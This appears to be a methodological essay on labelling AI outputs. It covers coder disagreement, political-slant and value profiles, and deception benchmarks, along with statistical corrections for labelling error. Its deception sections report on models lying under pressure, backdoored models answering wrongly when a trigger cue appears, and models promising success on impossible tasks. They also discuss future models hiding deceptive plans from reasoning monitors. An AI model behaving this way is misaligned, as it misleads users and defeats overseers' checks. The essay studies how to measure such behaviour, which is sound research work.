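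The developer should also look at where the changed labels fall. Scattered changes suggest slips, while changes concentrated on a few responses suggest that those responses are ambiguous. In a conversation labelled turn by turn, some changes may only shift the point where the harm begins. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) describes a person who repeatedly labelled the parts of ancient Sumerian stories. In two of the texts, the person often applied the same label one passage earlier or later than before.

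Relabelling misses consistent errors, so the next check is to count how many of the disputed responses each coder flagged. If two coders disagree on 80 responses and each flagged 40 of them, neither is stricter overall, but if one flagged 70 and the other 10, they are applying different thresholds or rules. In the psychiatrists' study, A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports a similar gap between a new annotator, who marked 67% of items as stigmatising, and the two experienced annotators, who marked 30% and 25%.

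Opposite habits can cancel out in the total, as they would for the invented coders Alice and Bob, so there should be a separate count for each kind of harm.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents a tool that combines these checks, agreement with oneself and agreement with others, into a score for each coder. It's better to keep the two figures separate, because a careless coder will score low on both, while a coder with an unusual but consistent standard will score high on self-agreement and low on agreement with others. Aroyo and colleagues instead removed 19 DICES raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That is sensible for a crowd, but Rater C had a reason for giving nearly every response the same score on boundaries.

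Next, the developer should rewrite the part of the rule that covers the disputed responses and test it on new responses, because the old ones would partly test whether the coders remember the discussion. If the disagreement disappears, the rule was unclear. If the coders understand the new wording and still disagree, they probably have different standards.

Finally, somebody should interview the coders about disputed responses without first telling them how the others voted. A coder may admit to having missed a sentence, point to a gap in the rule, or defend the label after reading both the response and the rule correctly. The interviewer should then check the explanation against the labels. If C's account is right, the few responses with high marks on boundaries should contain a reminder that the writer is an AI, which anyone with the data can check. Another way to test such an account is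 to infer each coder's rule from the labels.

| What the checks find | Likely source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coders disagree with themselves about as often as with each other, and neither is stricter | Slips | Add coders and take a majority vote |
| One coder is stricter until somebody explains the instructions again | Misunderstanding | Relabel that coder's work |
| Disagreement disappears on new responses under a clearer rule | Ambiguous rule | Adopt the new rule and relabel the affected responses |
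| Coders change their minds about the same few responses, even under a clearer rule | Ambiguous text | Record these responses as uncertain |
| A coder is consistent, understands the rule and defends the label | Different standard | Report results separately for each standard |

Adding coders is the easiest of these remedies to overuse. In BabelSafe, the majority view of ten people matched the label on an AI response 82.7% of the time. If individuals had disagreed with the labels at random, the majority would have matched 89% of the time. The disagreements must have clustered on particular responses, where an eleventh coder would not help much.

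Separate reporting can change a result. If a score of 3 were the pass mark for boundaries, A would pass every response and C would fail at least 92% of them. An averaged failure rate would hide that the result depends almost entirely on whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI.

### Keeping the disagreement and choosing a rule

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a defect. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset so that users could see the full spread of votes instead of a single answer.

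A majority vote gives the same label to a response that 51% of people call unsafe and one that 99% do. It can also repeatedly overrule the same people. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES objected to some kinds of response that the majority accepted. A model trained only on majority labels would get no information about these objections.

Averaging can also produce a judgment that no expert made. A 4 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from another average to 3, which on the boundaries scale means a partial disclaimer with slightly overbearing advice. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical approach before they start, so that researchers can separate the ratings by approach. They also suggest handling responses more cautiously, or sending them to a person, when experts disagree strongly.

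When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, a deployed chatbot must either include a reminder that it is an AI or leave it out, even if labellers disagree about which is right, so any method of using the preserved labels amounts to choosing a rule. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the objections of under-represented groups to the majority's rules. That protects minorities, but if five groups each object to a different 4% of otherwise acceptable replies, the system will block 20% of them. Sending disputed replies to a human reviewer leaves the choice to the reviewer, and somebody in a crisis may not be able to wait.

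A developer can use different rules in different places. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), annotators judged whether a response was safe in a particular country's legal and social context, and separately whether it was culturally appropriate. This is a sensible way to avoid imposing one country's standard on another, but people within a country also disagree, so someone still has to choose the rule for each country.

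The strongest case is therefore for preserving disagreement in the data while having the system follow a single rule. A developer should keep every coder's label, state which rule the system follows and who chose it, and publish the results under the main alternative rules so that critics can see how much the choice matters. If the developer deletes the individual labels after a vote, nobody can calculate what another rule would have produced.

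The Manifesto Project treated a master coding as correct, so any departure from it by a trainee counted as an error. This is easier to defend for manifestos than for harm labels, because a fixed reading keeps manifesto data comparable even if another reading would have been equally reasonable. The expert labels in DICES serve a similar purpose, as do the senior reviewer's decisions on disputed labels in IndicSafe.

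The master coder's standard for harm may itself be in dispute, and users bear the consequences. A coder who disagrees with the master label may have made a mistake or have a serious objection to the standard. Correcting coders until they match the master label removes both kinds of disagreement, so developers should save the coders' first answers and ask about disagreements before correcting them.

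## Labelling values and political slant

Labels for values and political slant are the closest thing in AI testing to manifesto codes, because researchers add them up into a profile of the text's author. Manifesto researchers have long argued over whether emphasizing a subject counts as taking a side on it, and over what to divide the counts by. Researchers who profile AI models this way face the same two questions.

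### Four profiles from 2025

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude models to list the values that Claude expressed in conversations with the public. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked Americans to judge the slant of models' answers. Harrison (2025) summarises their study in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. In autumn 2025, OpenAI published its own tests in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, and Anthropic published its own in *Measuring political bias in Claude*.

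| | Unit | Labels | Who labelled each unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Conversation | 3,307 values, in 266, then 26, then 5 groups | One model | Share of conversations or of all value labels |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Answer to one question | Slanted or not, and in which direction | Members of the public, with about 250 judgements for each model and question | Average judgement |
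| OpenAI | Response | Five kinds of bias | One model | Average score from 0 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Pair of responses | Even-handedness, opposing views, refusals | One model | Percentage with each property |

Three of the four rely on a single model for the main labelling, much as most manifestos had a single coder.

### Checking values that nobody listed in advance

Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A model discarded those that called mainly for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described each value it found in one to four words, finding four per conversation on average, and software grouped the descriptions. Practical values made up 31.4% of the labels and personal values 11.1%. Here too, the percentages depend on the denominator. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations but made up only about 6% of all labels.

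To check the labels, six reviewers read 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They thought of the values they would have listed, then judged whether the model had covered them without reading too much into the text. They approved 98.8% of the model's lists. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether the reviewers agreed with each other.

Approving a list is much easier than reproducing it. If a user asks how to refuse a cousin a loan, one labeller might describe the chatbot's advice as "honesty, healthy boundaries" and another as "tact, family harmony, financial prudence". A reviewer could reasonably approve either list, though they have no label in common. The 98.8% is good evidence that the labels are defensible, but it doesn't show that a second labeller would produce the same profile. To test that, two labellers would have to label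 the same conversations separately, and the researchers could compare their lists at each level of grouping.

Letting the labeller invent the categories turned up values that standard psychological lists mostly lack, such as "logical coherence". It also turned up rare ones such as "dominance", which led the researchers to possible attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. But a fresh run on a new model would probably produce a different list. Anyone who wants to compare models over time should freeze the list after the first run, as the Manifesto Project did.

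### Asking readers, and asking models

In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents made 180,126 evaluations without knowing which model had written an answer. On 18 of the 30 topics, respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven.

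An average of such judgements depends on who gives them. If Republicans place an answer 0.5 points to the left and Democrats place it 0.1 points to the left, the average is 0.3 for a panel with equal numbers of each and 0.2 for a panel with three Democrats for every Republican. A representative sample matches the mix of parties in one country at one time, so its average describes how that public reads the answers.

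In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that contested questions have no correct answer, so ordinary users' perceptions are the right standard. He also objects to companies grading their own models, partly because models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. His case for relying on users' perceptions is strong for questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, but weaker where the facts are clear, since readers may see a slant in a true statement they dislike. Hall told Harrison that a tone of simply stating the facts might itself come across as biased.

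Anthropic's test avoids asking where the centre lies. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides whether one response is better or both are similarly helpful, and the even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs in the last group. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. (Newer models have since replaced these.)

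This score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that writes better essays for the left in 10% of pairs scores 90%, and so does a model that favours each side in 5% of pairs, although only the first leans left. The score also leaves out the opinions a model gives when nobody asks it to argue a side. In a later round of the public survey, Grok came out as the most left-leaning of the major models. Grok 4's score of 96% does not contradict that, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when asked what the law should be.

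Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the pairs of responses. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 94%. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that models were substantially more consistent than people. But *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Anthropic's technical notes, gives kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of 0.55 and 0.76 for the two pairs of models. Most pairs of responses were even-handed, so graders would often agree by chance.

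The human graders' 85% agreement is hard to interpret without its kappa. If they used two labels equally often, kappa was 0.70. If chance agreement was about 82%, as in the GPT-5 comparison, kappa was only about 0.16.

The model graders also applied the rule differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was pleasant and neutral but never made the argument the user had asked for. Claude marked such pairs as failures. The gap between graders was largest for Llama 4, the model with the worst score.

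OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the responses for faults such as dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, or covering only one side. OpenAI checked the grader against reference responses but doesn't report how closely it agreed with people. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The reference responses, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, also scored above zero, so a score slightly above zero is poor evidence of bias.

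### Several people per answer

Two studies compared three people's ratings of political stance with those of models. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), people rated 200 AI answers on ten topics, and the ratings of any two people correlated at 0.77 on average. Their consensus correlated at 0.85 with the median rating of three model judges, but the two fell on the same side of neutral for only 80.5% of the answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.626 between average human and model ratings, for 100 answers on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers chose these answers from the condition in which the model judges agreed least. Correlations also don't capture constant differences between coders, so two people's ratings can correlate perfectly even when they disagree about which models lean left.

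*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a person's ratings of AI-written political messages with a model's. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.900 for naming sources and evidence but 0.583 for appeals to morals and values. As with harm, agreement was better when raters could point to particular words.

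### Mentioning a subject and taking a side

Salience is how much attention a text gives an issue, and position is the side it takes. The Manifesto Project began from the theory that parties mostly endorse the same policies and compete by stressing the issues on which voters trust them. If that is right, a party that writes more about crime shows its position by doing so.

Lowe and colleagues reply that many issues plainly have two sides, and they list 17 manifesto categories that have no natural opposite in the scheme. They quote a 1988 Danish Liberal manifesto, which insisted that environmental policy should not leave Danish companies worse off than foreign competitors. The scheme has a category for favouring environmental protection but none for opposing it. They propose adding up the statements on both sides of an issue to measure its importance, and comparing the two sides to measure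 the party's position.

The same confusion can reverse the label on a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user asks whether to keep the death penalty, and the chatbot recommends keeping it for the worst murders because it may deter them, despite the risk of executing innocent people, the cost of trials and unequal sentencing. A coder could sensibly label either each consideration or the recommendation. Labelling each consideration gives a left-leaning answer, because three points favour abolition and one opposes it, while labelling the recommendation gives a right-leaning one.

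A list of the values discussed in an answer can hide the position it takes. Two chatbots might both discuss honesty and loyalty when advising a student whose friend cheated in an exam, but one might recommend reporting the friend and the other keeping quiet. A coder who lists only the values would give both chatbots the same profile. The coder should therefore also record which value prevailed.

Labellers often disagree about whether a text takes a side at all. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI-written feedback on proposed US regulations, used a model to compare AI claims with claims from real public comments. When that model labelled two claims as opposed, four other models confirmed the label only 18% to 33% of the time, and mostly labelled the claims as merely related. When two judges both assigned a direction, they agreed on it 71% to 84% of the time.

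It helps to label a response's type and stance separately, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) does. Its two model judges agreed on the type for 93.9% of answers (kappa 0.885). Agreement was lowest on climate change, at 88.6%, because the judges differed over whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position. The codebook has to settle that question, because adding coders would not resolve the disagreement.

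### Three formulas for one set of counts

Suppose coders have labelled the statements in two models' answers to the same political questions as left, right or neutral. Lowe and colleagues compare three ways to turn counts of such labels into a score. The first is the rile formula, the second leaves neutral statements out of the denominator, and the third takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to left. In the third, they add 0.5 to each count so that the score can be calculated even when one side has no statements.

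| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning statements (R) | 20 | 20 |
| Left-leaning statements (L) | 40 | 40 |
| Neutral statements | 40 | 340 |
| All statements (N) | 100 | 400 |
| (R − L) / N | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| (R − L) / (R + L) | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| log((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)) | −0.68 | −0.68 |

The first formula makes A four times as slanted as B because neutral text dilutes the score, as it does for manifestos. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias has a similar weakness, since most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political and 5% of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.005%.

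The second formula fails to reflect the number of statements when they are all on one side. A model with one left-leaning statement and no right-leaning ones scores −1, and so does a model with 40 left-leaning statements and no right-leaning ones. The logarithm gives them −1.10 and −4.39. It also gives each further statement on the same side less weight than the one before, which Lowe and colleagues defend by analogy with how people perceive loudness. When they compared the formulas with experts' placements of parties on social policy and the environment, the logarithm followed those placements most closely.

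It is still unstable with small counts, because a single stray label produces that −1.10. A tester should therefore publish a margin of error. The approximation Lowe and colleagues suggest gives models A and B a 95% interval from −1.21 to −0.15, though this excludes error from a coder's habits.

There is a case for keeping neutral text in the denominator. About one in seven statements in B's answers is slanted, compared with three in five in A's, so B may influence readers less. People in the survey by Westwood and colleagues also saw less slant when the researchers instructed a model to be neutral, which made its answers more ambivalent. The first formula is a reasonable measure of how much slant a reader sees, and the logarithm is a better measure of which side the slanted statements favour. Publishing R, L and N lets readers calculate both.

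No formula determines where the political centre is. Lowe and colleagues warn that zero on their scale is not automatically a centrist position, because its meaning depends on the categories and on the country's politics. Däubler and Benoit, in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, estimate statistically how each category relates to left and right instead of fixing this in advance. For AI models, it is safer to claim that one leans further left than another on the same prompts than to claim that either is neutral.

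### Whose values the answer contains

Benoit, Laver and colleagues (2012), in *How to scale coded text units without bias*, warn that coding other documents as if they were election platforms causes serious error in left-right scores. A chatbot's answer is even less like a platform than those documents are, because the user picks the subject and often the side, whereas a party decides what its manifesto covers and what to say about it.

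OpenAI found that emotionally charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and that strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect. In Huang and colleagues' data, Claude repeated one of the user's values in 20.1% of the conversations where it supported those values, but in only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. If 60% of users wrote left-wing prompts and 40% wrote right-wing ones, a model that only echoed them would score −20 on rile, and that score would reflect the users' politics. Testers should therefore give every model the same prompts and report the results separately for each political framing.

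Some model outputs express values only because the request calls for them. Huang and colleagues discuss a user who asks Claude to write a prayer. Religious devotion shapes the text, but it is doubtful whether Claude holds that value. The labelling model also tended to overstate Claude's support for a user's values when the user had asked for persuasive writing, such as a social media post. Coders should label commissioned writing separately from advice the model gives in its own voice.

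Huang and colleagues also separately counted the values that Claude stated outright, and found more of them when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted. But a stated value is weak evidence of conduct. A model working as an agent could write that it takes privacy seriously and then copy a customer's records into a public folder. A coder who saw only the message would record privacy as one of its values. This is less of a problem for manifestos, because researchers code them to learn what a party promised, even if it later breaks the promise, whereas people who ask about a model's values usually want to know what it will do.

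## Labelling honesty and deception

A manifesto coder can record a promise to cut taxes without deciding whether the party means it, but someone who labels a chatbot's answer as honest or deceptive has to make a very similar judgement about the model. A false statement may be an ordinary mistake, and it is dishonest only if the model holds, or in some way represents, something else as true. The labeller therefore has to judge what the model believes as well as what the answer states, but can read only the answer.

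### Two judgements in one label

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured what a model states separately from what it believes. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). They first give the model a task in which a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal. In separate conversations without that pressure, they ask about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. A model judge identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief.

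| Statement under pressure | Answer without pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie, though the statement is true |

If the model avoids the question under pressure, or has no consistent answer without it, the example does not count as a lie.

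To check the labels, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their results matched the model judge's 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. The hand labelling is a good test of whether the judge reads answers as a person would, but it cannot show that an answer given without pressure reveals what the model believes, because the people and the judge read the same answers.

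A coder who makes two judgements can get either one wrong. Suppose a coder identifies the statement and the belief correctly 90% of the time each, and the errors are independent. Both judgements are then right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). For a yes-or-no fact, both are wrong in another 1% of cases and the errors cancel out, so the final label is right 82% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 answers are lies, this coder will flag 82 of them along with 162 honest answers, and report a rate of 24.4% instead of 10%. A tester who knows the error rates can correct some of this afterwards.

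Many definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive. If a coder judged intention separately and was also right 90% of the time, all three judgements would be right 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues avoid this by writing the intention into the scenarios, and acknowledge that they do not check for it.

### What the model takes to be true

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that scenarios of this kind often leave the model's belief unclear. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which it plays a secret service agent hiding an incident from the President. Gemini described itself snapping to attention and then assured the President that every document was secure. Under the MASK rules this is a lie because it contradicts facts in the prompt. For this group of examples, those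 facts stand in for the model's belief, and nobody asks the model separately. But a novelist who writes a lying character is not lying to anyone, and Gemini may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction.

There is some evidence that it did. When the researchers asked Gemini to guess the job of the person most likely to write such a prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. Telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it call itself Gemini again. Neither test settles what Gemini assumed while writing, since asking a model whether a scenario is realistic may itself make it notice the problem.

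A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini admit otherwise. A coder who compared this with Gemini's usual account of itself would find a contradiction and record a lie, though the model may have accepted what the prompt told it. Ren and colleagues guard against this by leaving out prompts that offer "new evidence" against the fact in question.

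Asking a model how likely its answer is to be right doesn't always show whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked this of models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a female name. Two of the models answered at least 90% of questions correctly without the cue. With it, they gave false answers and rated them, on average, about 85% likely to be true. A coder who relies on the ratings will call these answers honest mistakes, while one who relies on the models' correct answers without the cue will call them lies. Asad and colleagues lean towards the first reading, but the ratings come from the same model as the answers and could be false too.

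### How often people agree

Given all this, the published agreement figures look surprisingly good. In *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 600 responses to scenarios that pressured a model to mislead. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied deception in software engineering and used human labels on a sample to choose a model judge. Asad and colleagues used student volunteers to test their model judge. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), 18 models played simple games in which they chose a move and sent the other player a message about it.

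| | What the coders decided | Coders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Whether a response was deceptive | Two experts on AI deception | Kappa 0.836 overall, 0.554 for education |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a model hid a problem it had noticed (50 responses) or helped a user mislead others (50) | Two researchers | 92% and 90% initial agreement |
| Asad and colleagues | Whether a response was deceptive, with "unclear" allowed | Student volunteers, by majority | Model judge's F1 of 0.916 on deceptive responses, unclear ones left out |
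| Taylor and Bergen | Which move a message announced | One person and one model | 846 of 12,960 labels differed |

Cai and colleagues' two experts worked from the same theory of human deception, which divides it into inventing facts, concealing them and being deliberately vague. Their agreement shows that two specialists can apply the theory consistently, but not that the theory correctly separates deception from honesty.

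The scenarios also made the labelling much easier. In one, a publicist agrees to help a celebrity invent an illness, and the model has to write the tweet. Coders know from the prompt that the illness is invented, so they do not have to work out what the model believes. Coders labelling real conversations are seldom given the facts and the motive in advance.

The experts agreed much less on education, where they disagreed about 26 of the 120 responses. That was more than half of their 49 disagreements over all 600 responses. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling deliberate vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires. That is plausible for a lesson, but one of their education examples is a request to invent an academic award for a conference speaker, which involves no teaching. The explanation should be checked against the disputed responses. The experts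 settled all their disputes by discussion, so the final labels no longer show which cases were hard.

Leaving out unclear cases has a similar effect. Suppose people mark 40 of 200 responses as unclear, and a model judge agrees with them on 90% of the other 160. The published figure will be 90%, but the judge still has to label the other 40 when someone uses it to calculate a rate. If half of those labels are wrong, the judge is right on only 82% of the 200 responses.

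The share of a judge's deception flags that are correct also depends on how many of the responses are deceptive. In Asad and colleagues' test, people agreed with 94.4% of the judge's deception flags, and the reported error rates imply that about two-thirds of the responses were deceptive. If only 10% had been deceptive, the same error rates would have made more than half of the flags wrong. Asad and colleagues also gave their detailed rules to three other model judges and had all four label the same 600 responses. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, so the labels still depended considerably on which model applied the rules.

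Liu and colleagues calculated each percentage from 50 responses and did not correct for chance agreement. With a sample that small, an observed 92% is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 97%.

Taylor and Bergen's coders had the easiest task, because they did not label deception. A person read each message without knowing which game it came from and recorded which of two moves it announced, if either. GPT-4o mini did the same, and its labels differed from the person's on 6.5% of the messages. A second person read those 846 messages and agreed with the first on 611. A program then compared each announced move with the real one. The high agreement shows that the messages were easy to read, but whether a mismatch is deception depends on how deception is defined.

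### The case for a narrow definition

Taylor and Bergen deliberately leave intention out of their definition of deception because researchers have not settled whether it makes sense to attribute intentions to language models. They borrow their approach from the study of animals, where a biologist can call a bird deceptive for feigning an injury without claiming to know what it has in mind. Similarly, they count a model's message as deceptive if it misstates the move and the model would gain from the other player believing it.

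This argument is strong because a label is usable only if different people can apply it to the same text and get the same result, and anyone can compare a message with a move. Cai and colleagues add that knowing a model's intention would not show how it misled the reader, whereas a coder can identify which fact a response left out or distorted. A customer who buys the wrong insurance because a chatbot hid an exclusion loses the same amount of money whatever was going on inside the model.

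But a mismatch can also come from confusion. Taylor and Bergen address this in the experiment's design, without asking more of the coder. They also ran the game with the other player moving first, so the message could no longer influence anything. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their moves significantly more often when the message could still matter. This is evidence that the mismatches were not just noise, but it concerns each model's general tendency and cannot show which individual messages were deceptive.

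Smith and colleagues would still want more, because they are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a model acts for the effect it expects to have on someone's beliefs. They compare it with a poker player's bluff, and contrast it with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. If the dog keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, it has probably just learned a trick and isn't thinking about what the owner believes. A labeller cannot tell a bluff from a learned trick using one transcript, and a detector that catches one may miss the other.

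The best answer is to keep the narrow label and give it an equally narrow name. The labels can support the claim that the message misstated the move in 30% of games, but not that the model schemes in 30% of games, even if the coders agree closely.

### Labels that rest on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a direct way to observe what they believe. If a model writes that a product is unsafe and that it will hide this from the customer, the label is seldom in doubt. Asad and colleagues' judge reads the reasoning along with the answer. Liu and colleagues ask each model to record its thoughts in a separate field, and rely mainly on that field when a user asks for something impossible, such as proof that a program has no defects.

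A response counts as deceptive in their study if the thoughts show that the model noticed the problem and the answer promises success anyway. If the thoughts show no sign that it noticed, the response counts as a hallucination or a failure of ability. Without added rewards or pressure, 49.9% of responses were deceptive and 2.0% were failures. If a model noticed the problem but did not write it down, its responses would no longer count as deceptive, and its measured deception rate would fall even though users received the same false promise.

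Smith and colleagues accept that labels based on written reasoning are sound for the models they studied in 2025, which were much less capable when they could not write their thoughts down. But they object to treating an absence of deceptive reasoning as proof of honesty. The four reasoning models in Taylor and Bergen's study wrote more before misstating a move, but the evidence that they used more words such as "mislead" or "trick" was only mixed.

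The problem could grow as models improve. Smith and colleagues point out that models can do increasing amounts of thinking without writing it down, and may eventually be able to do enough for complex deception. Future models might also write their reasoning in a code that a monitor cannot read, or realise that they must leave deceptive plans out of their written reasoning to avoid detection.

Suppose an old model and a new one each deceive users in 40 of 1,000 answers. The old model's written reasoning states an intent to deceive in 30 of those answers, and the new model's does so in 10. Coders who rely on this reasoning will report that deception has fallen from 3% to 1%, and they may agree on every label. Testers can use a stated intent to deceive as evidence of deception, but they should not use its absence as evidence of honesty. They should also publish how many of their labels depend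 on written reasoning.

### Checking a reported deception rate

The first question about a reported deception rate is who was supposed to be deceived. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 64.3% for what they call passive deception, in which a model helps a user mislead somebody else, for example by reporting that a failed software release had succeeded. They count a response even if it includes a warning. This is reasonable to measure, but the user knew the truth, and the coder did not have to judge what the model believed. GPT-5.5 helped with 44.2% of such requests but misled the user about an impossible task in only 2.5% of cases.

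Comparisons between models on MASK depend on how answers that are neither honest nor dishonest are counted. Across all examples, two older models lied at similar rates, Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. But Claude was clearly honest in 47.6% of examples and Llama in only 21.6%, because Llama more often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Counting only answers that were clearly honest or dishonest, Llama lied 56% of the time and Claude 36%.

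The choice of prompts can raise the measured rate of deception before any coder sees an answer. Ren and colleagues kept a prompt only if, among other conditions, an AI had given a deceptive response to it. That makes sense for comparing models under pressure, but the resulting rate does not show how often a model lies in ordinary use.

A good study also reports how often the model makes false statements when deception would be pointless. If a model misstates its move in 12% of games where doing so could help it and in 9% of games where it could not, most of the 12% is probably confusion.

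If a model did the labelling, it matters how the researchers chose it. Liu and colleagues compared three candidates on the same 100 human-labelled responses and picked Kimi K2.6, which matched the human labels on 94, against 89 and 88 for the others. Because Kimi was the best of three on a small sample, it is likely to do slightly worse on new responses. It was also one of the seven models tested. It does not seem to have favoured itself, since its own rate of passive deception was the highest of the seven at 99.2%, but a fresh sample of human labels for each tested model would be better evidence.

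If the researchers have published their transcripts, a reader can check 20 of the flagged ones before looking at the explanations. For each, the reader should be able to name the person who would be misled, the false belief that person would form, and the evidence that the model knew better. Asad and colleagues' judge has to answer much the same questions before it flags a response. If the reader often cannot answer them, the reported rate probably counts mistakes, fiction or obedience to instructions as deception.

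## Correcting rates and comparisons for labelling error

The coder who had to judge both what a model stated and what it believed, and got each right 90% of the time, labelled 82% of answers correctly. In a batch where 10% of the answers were lies, this coder reported that 24.4% were. A tester who knows the 82% figure can calculate the true share of lies, x, from the reported share. The coder flags 82% of the lies and 18% of the other answers, so 0.82x + 0.18(1 − x) = 0.244, and x is 0.10.

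The algebra for correcting rates and comparisons is easy, but finding out how often a coder is right is much harder. Correction methods differ mainly in what they do when that accuracy is poorly known.

### Working back from the labels

The same reasoning works for any number of categories. Some of the units that a coder labels Law and Order really belong there, and others come from Welfare State Expansion and elsewhere. Adding up the contributions from every true category gives the share that the coder reports:

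observed shares = M × true shares

M is the misclassification matrix, arranged so that each column holds the probabilities for one true category. Multiplying by its inverse reverses the process:

true shares = M⁻¹ × observed shares

Bachl and Scharkow (2017), in *Correcting Measurement Error in Content Analysis*, call this correction "matrix back-calculation". They tested it on simulated data, varying how researchers collected information about the coders' errors. With an adequate set-up, the correction often removed much of the bias.

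The invented matrix that shrank a rile score from 25 to 15 is simple to invert. Its coder gave right-wing labels to 70% of right-wing units and 10% of all others, so the observed right-wing share was 0.1 plus 0.6 times the true share. The same formula applies to the left-wing share. The coder labelled 34% of units right-wing and 19% left-wing. Subtracting 10 percentage points from each and dividing by 0.6 gives true shares of 40% and 15%, which restores the score of 25.

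A full matrix for the Manifesto Project's 56 categories contains 3,080 separate probabilities, and estimating them would take far more data than Mikhaylov and colleagues had. They estimated their matrix by comparing test coders' answers with the handbook's official ones on only two extracts. Grouping the categories into right, left and neither reduces the number of probabilities to six, but each is then an average over many categories with different error rates, so it will change if a party writes about different subjects.

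A harm rate needs only two numbers. Let s be the share of harmful answers that coders catch, and f the share of harmless answers that they wrongly flag. Then

observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose coders catch 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and they label the outputs of two models.

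| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 5% | 2% |
| Harmful answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 4% | 1.6% |
| Harmless answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 4.75% | 4.9% |
| Observed harm rate | 8.75% | 6.5% |
| Corrected rate | (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 5% | (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2% |

Model A's true rate of harmful outputs is 2.5 times model B's, but its observed rate is only 1.35 times as high, because the coders wrongly flag nearly the same number of harmless outputs from each model.

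If two such coders labelled model A's answers and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 89% of the answers, with a kappa of about 0.33. A tester would probably trust the observed rate after seeing only the 89%, but might discard the labels after seeing only the kappa. The labels are good enough to recover the right answer, but the tester cannot work out how to do so from either figure.

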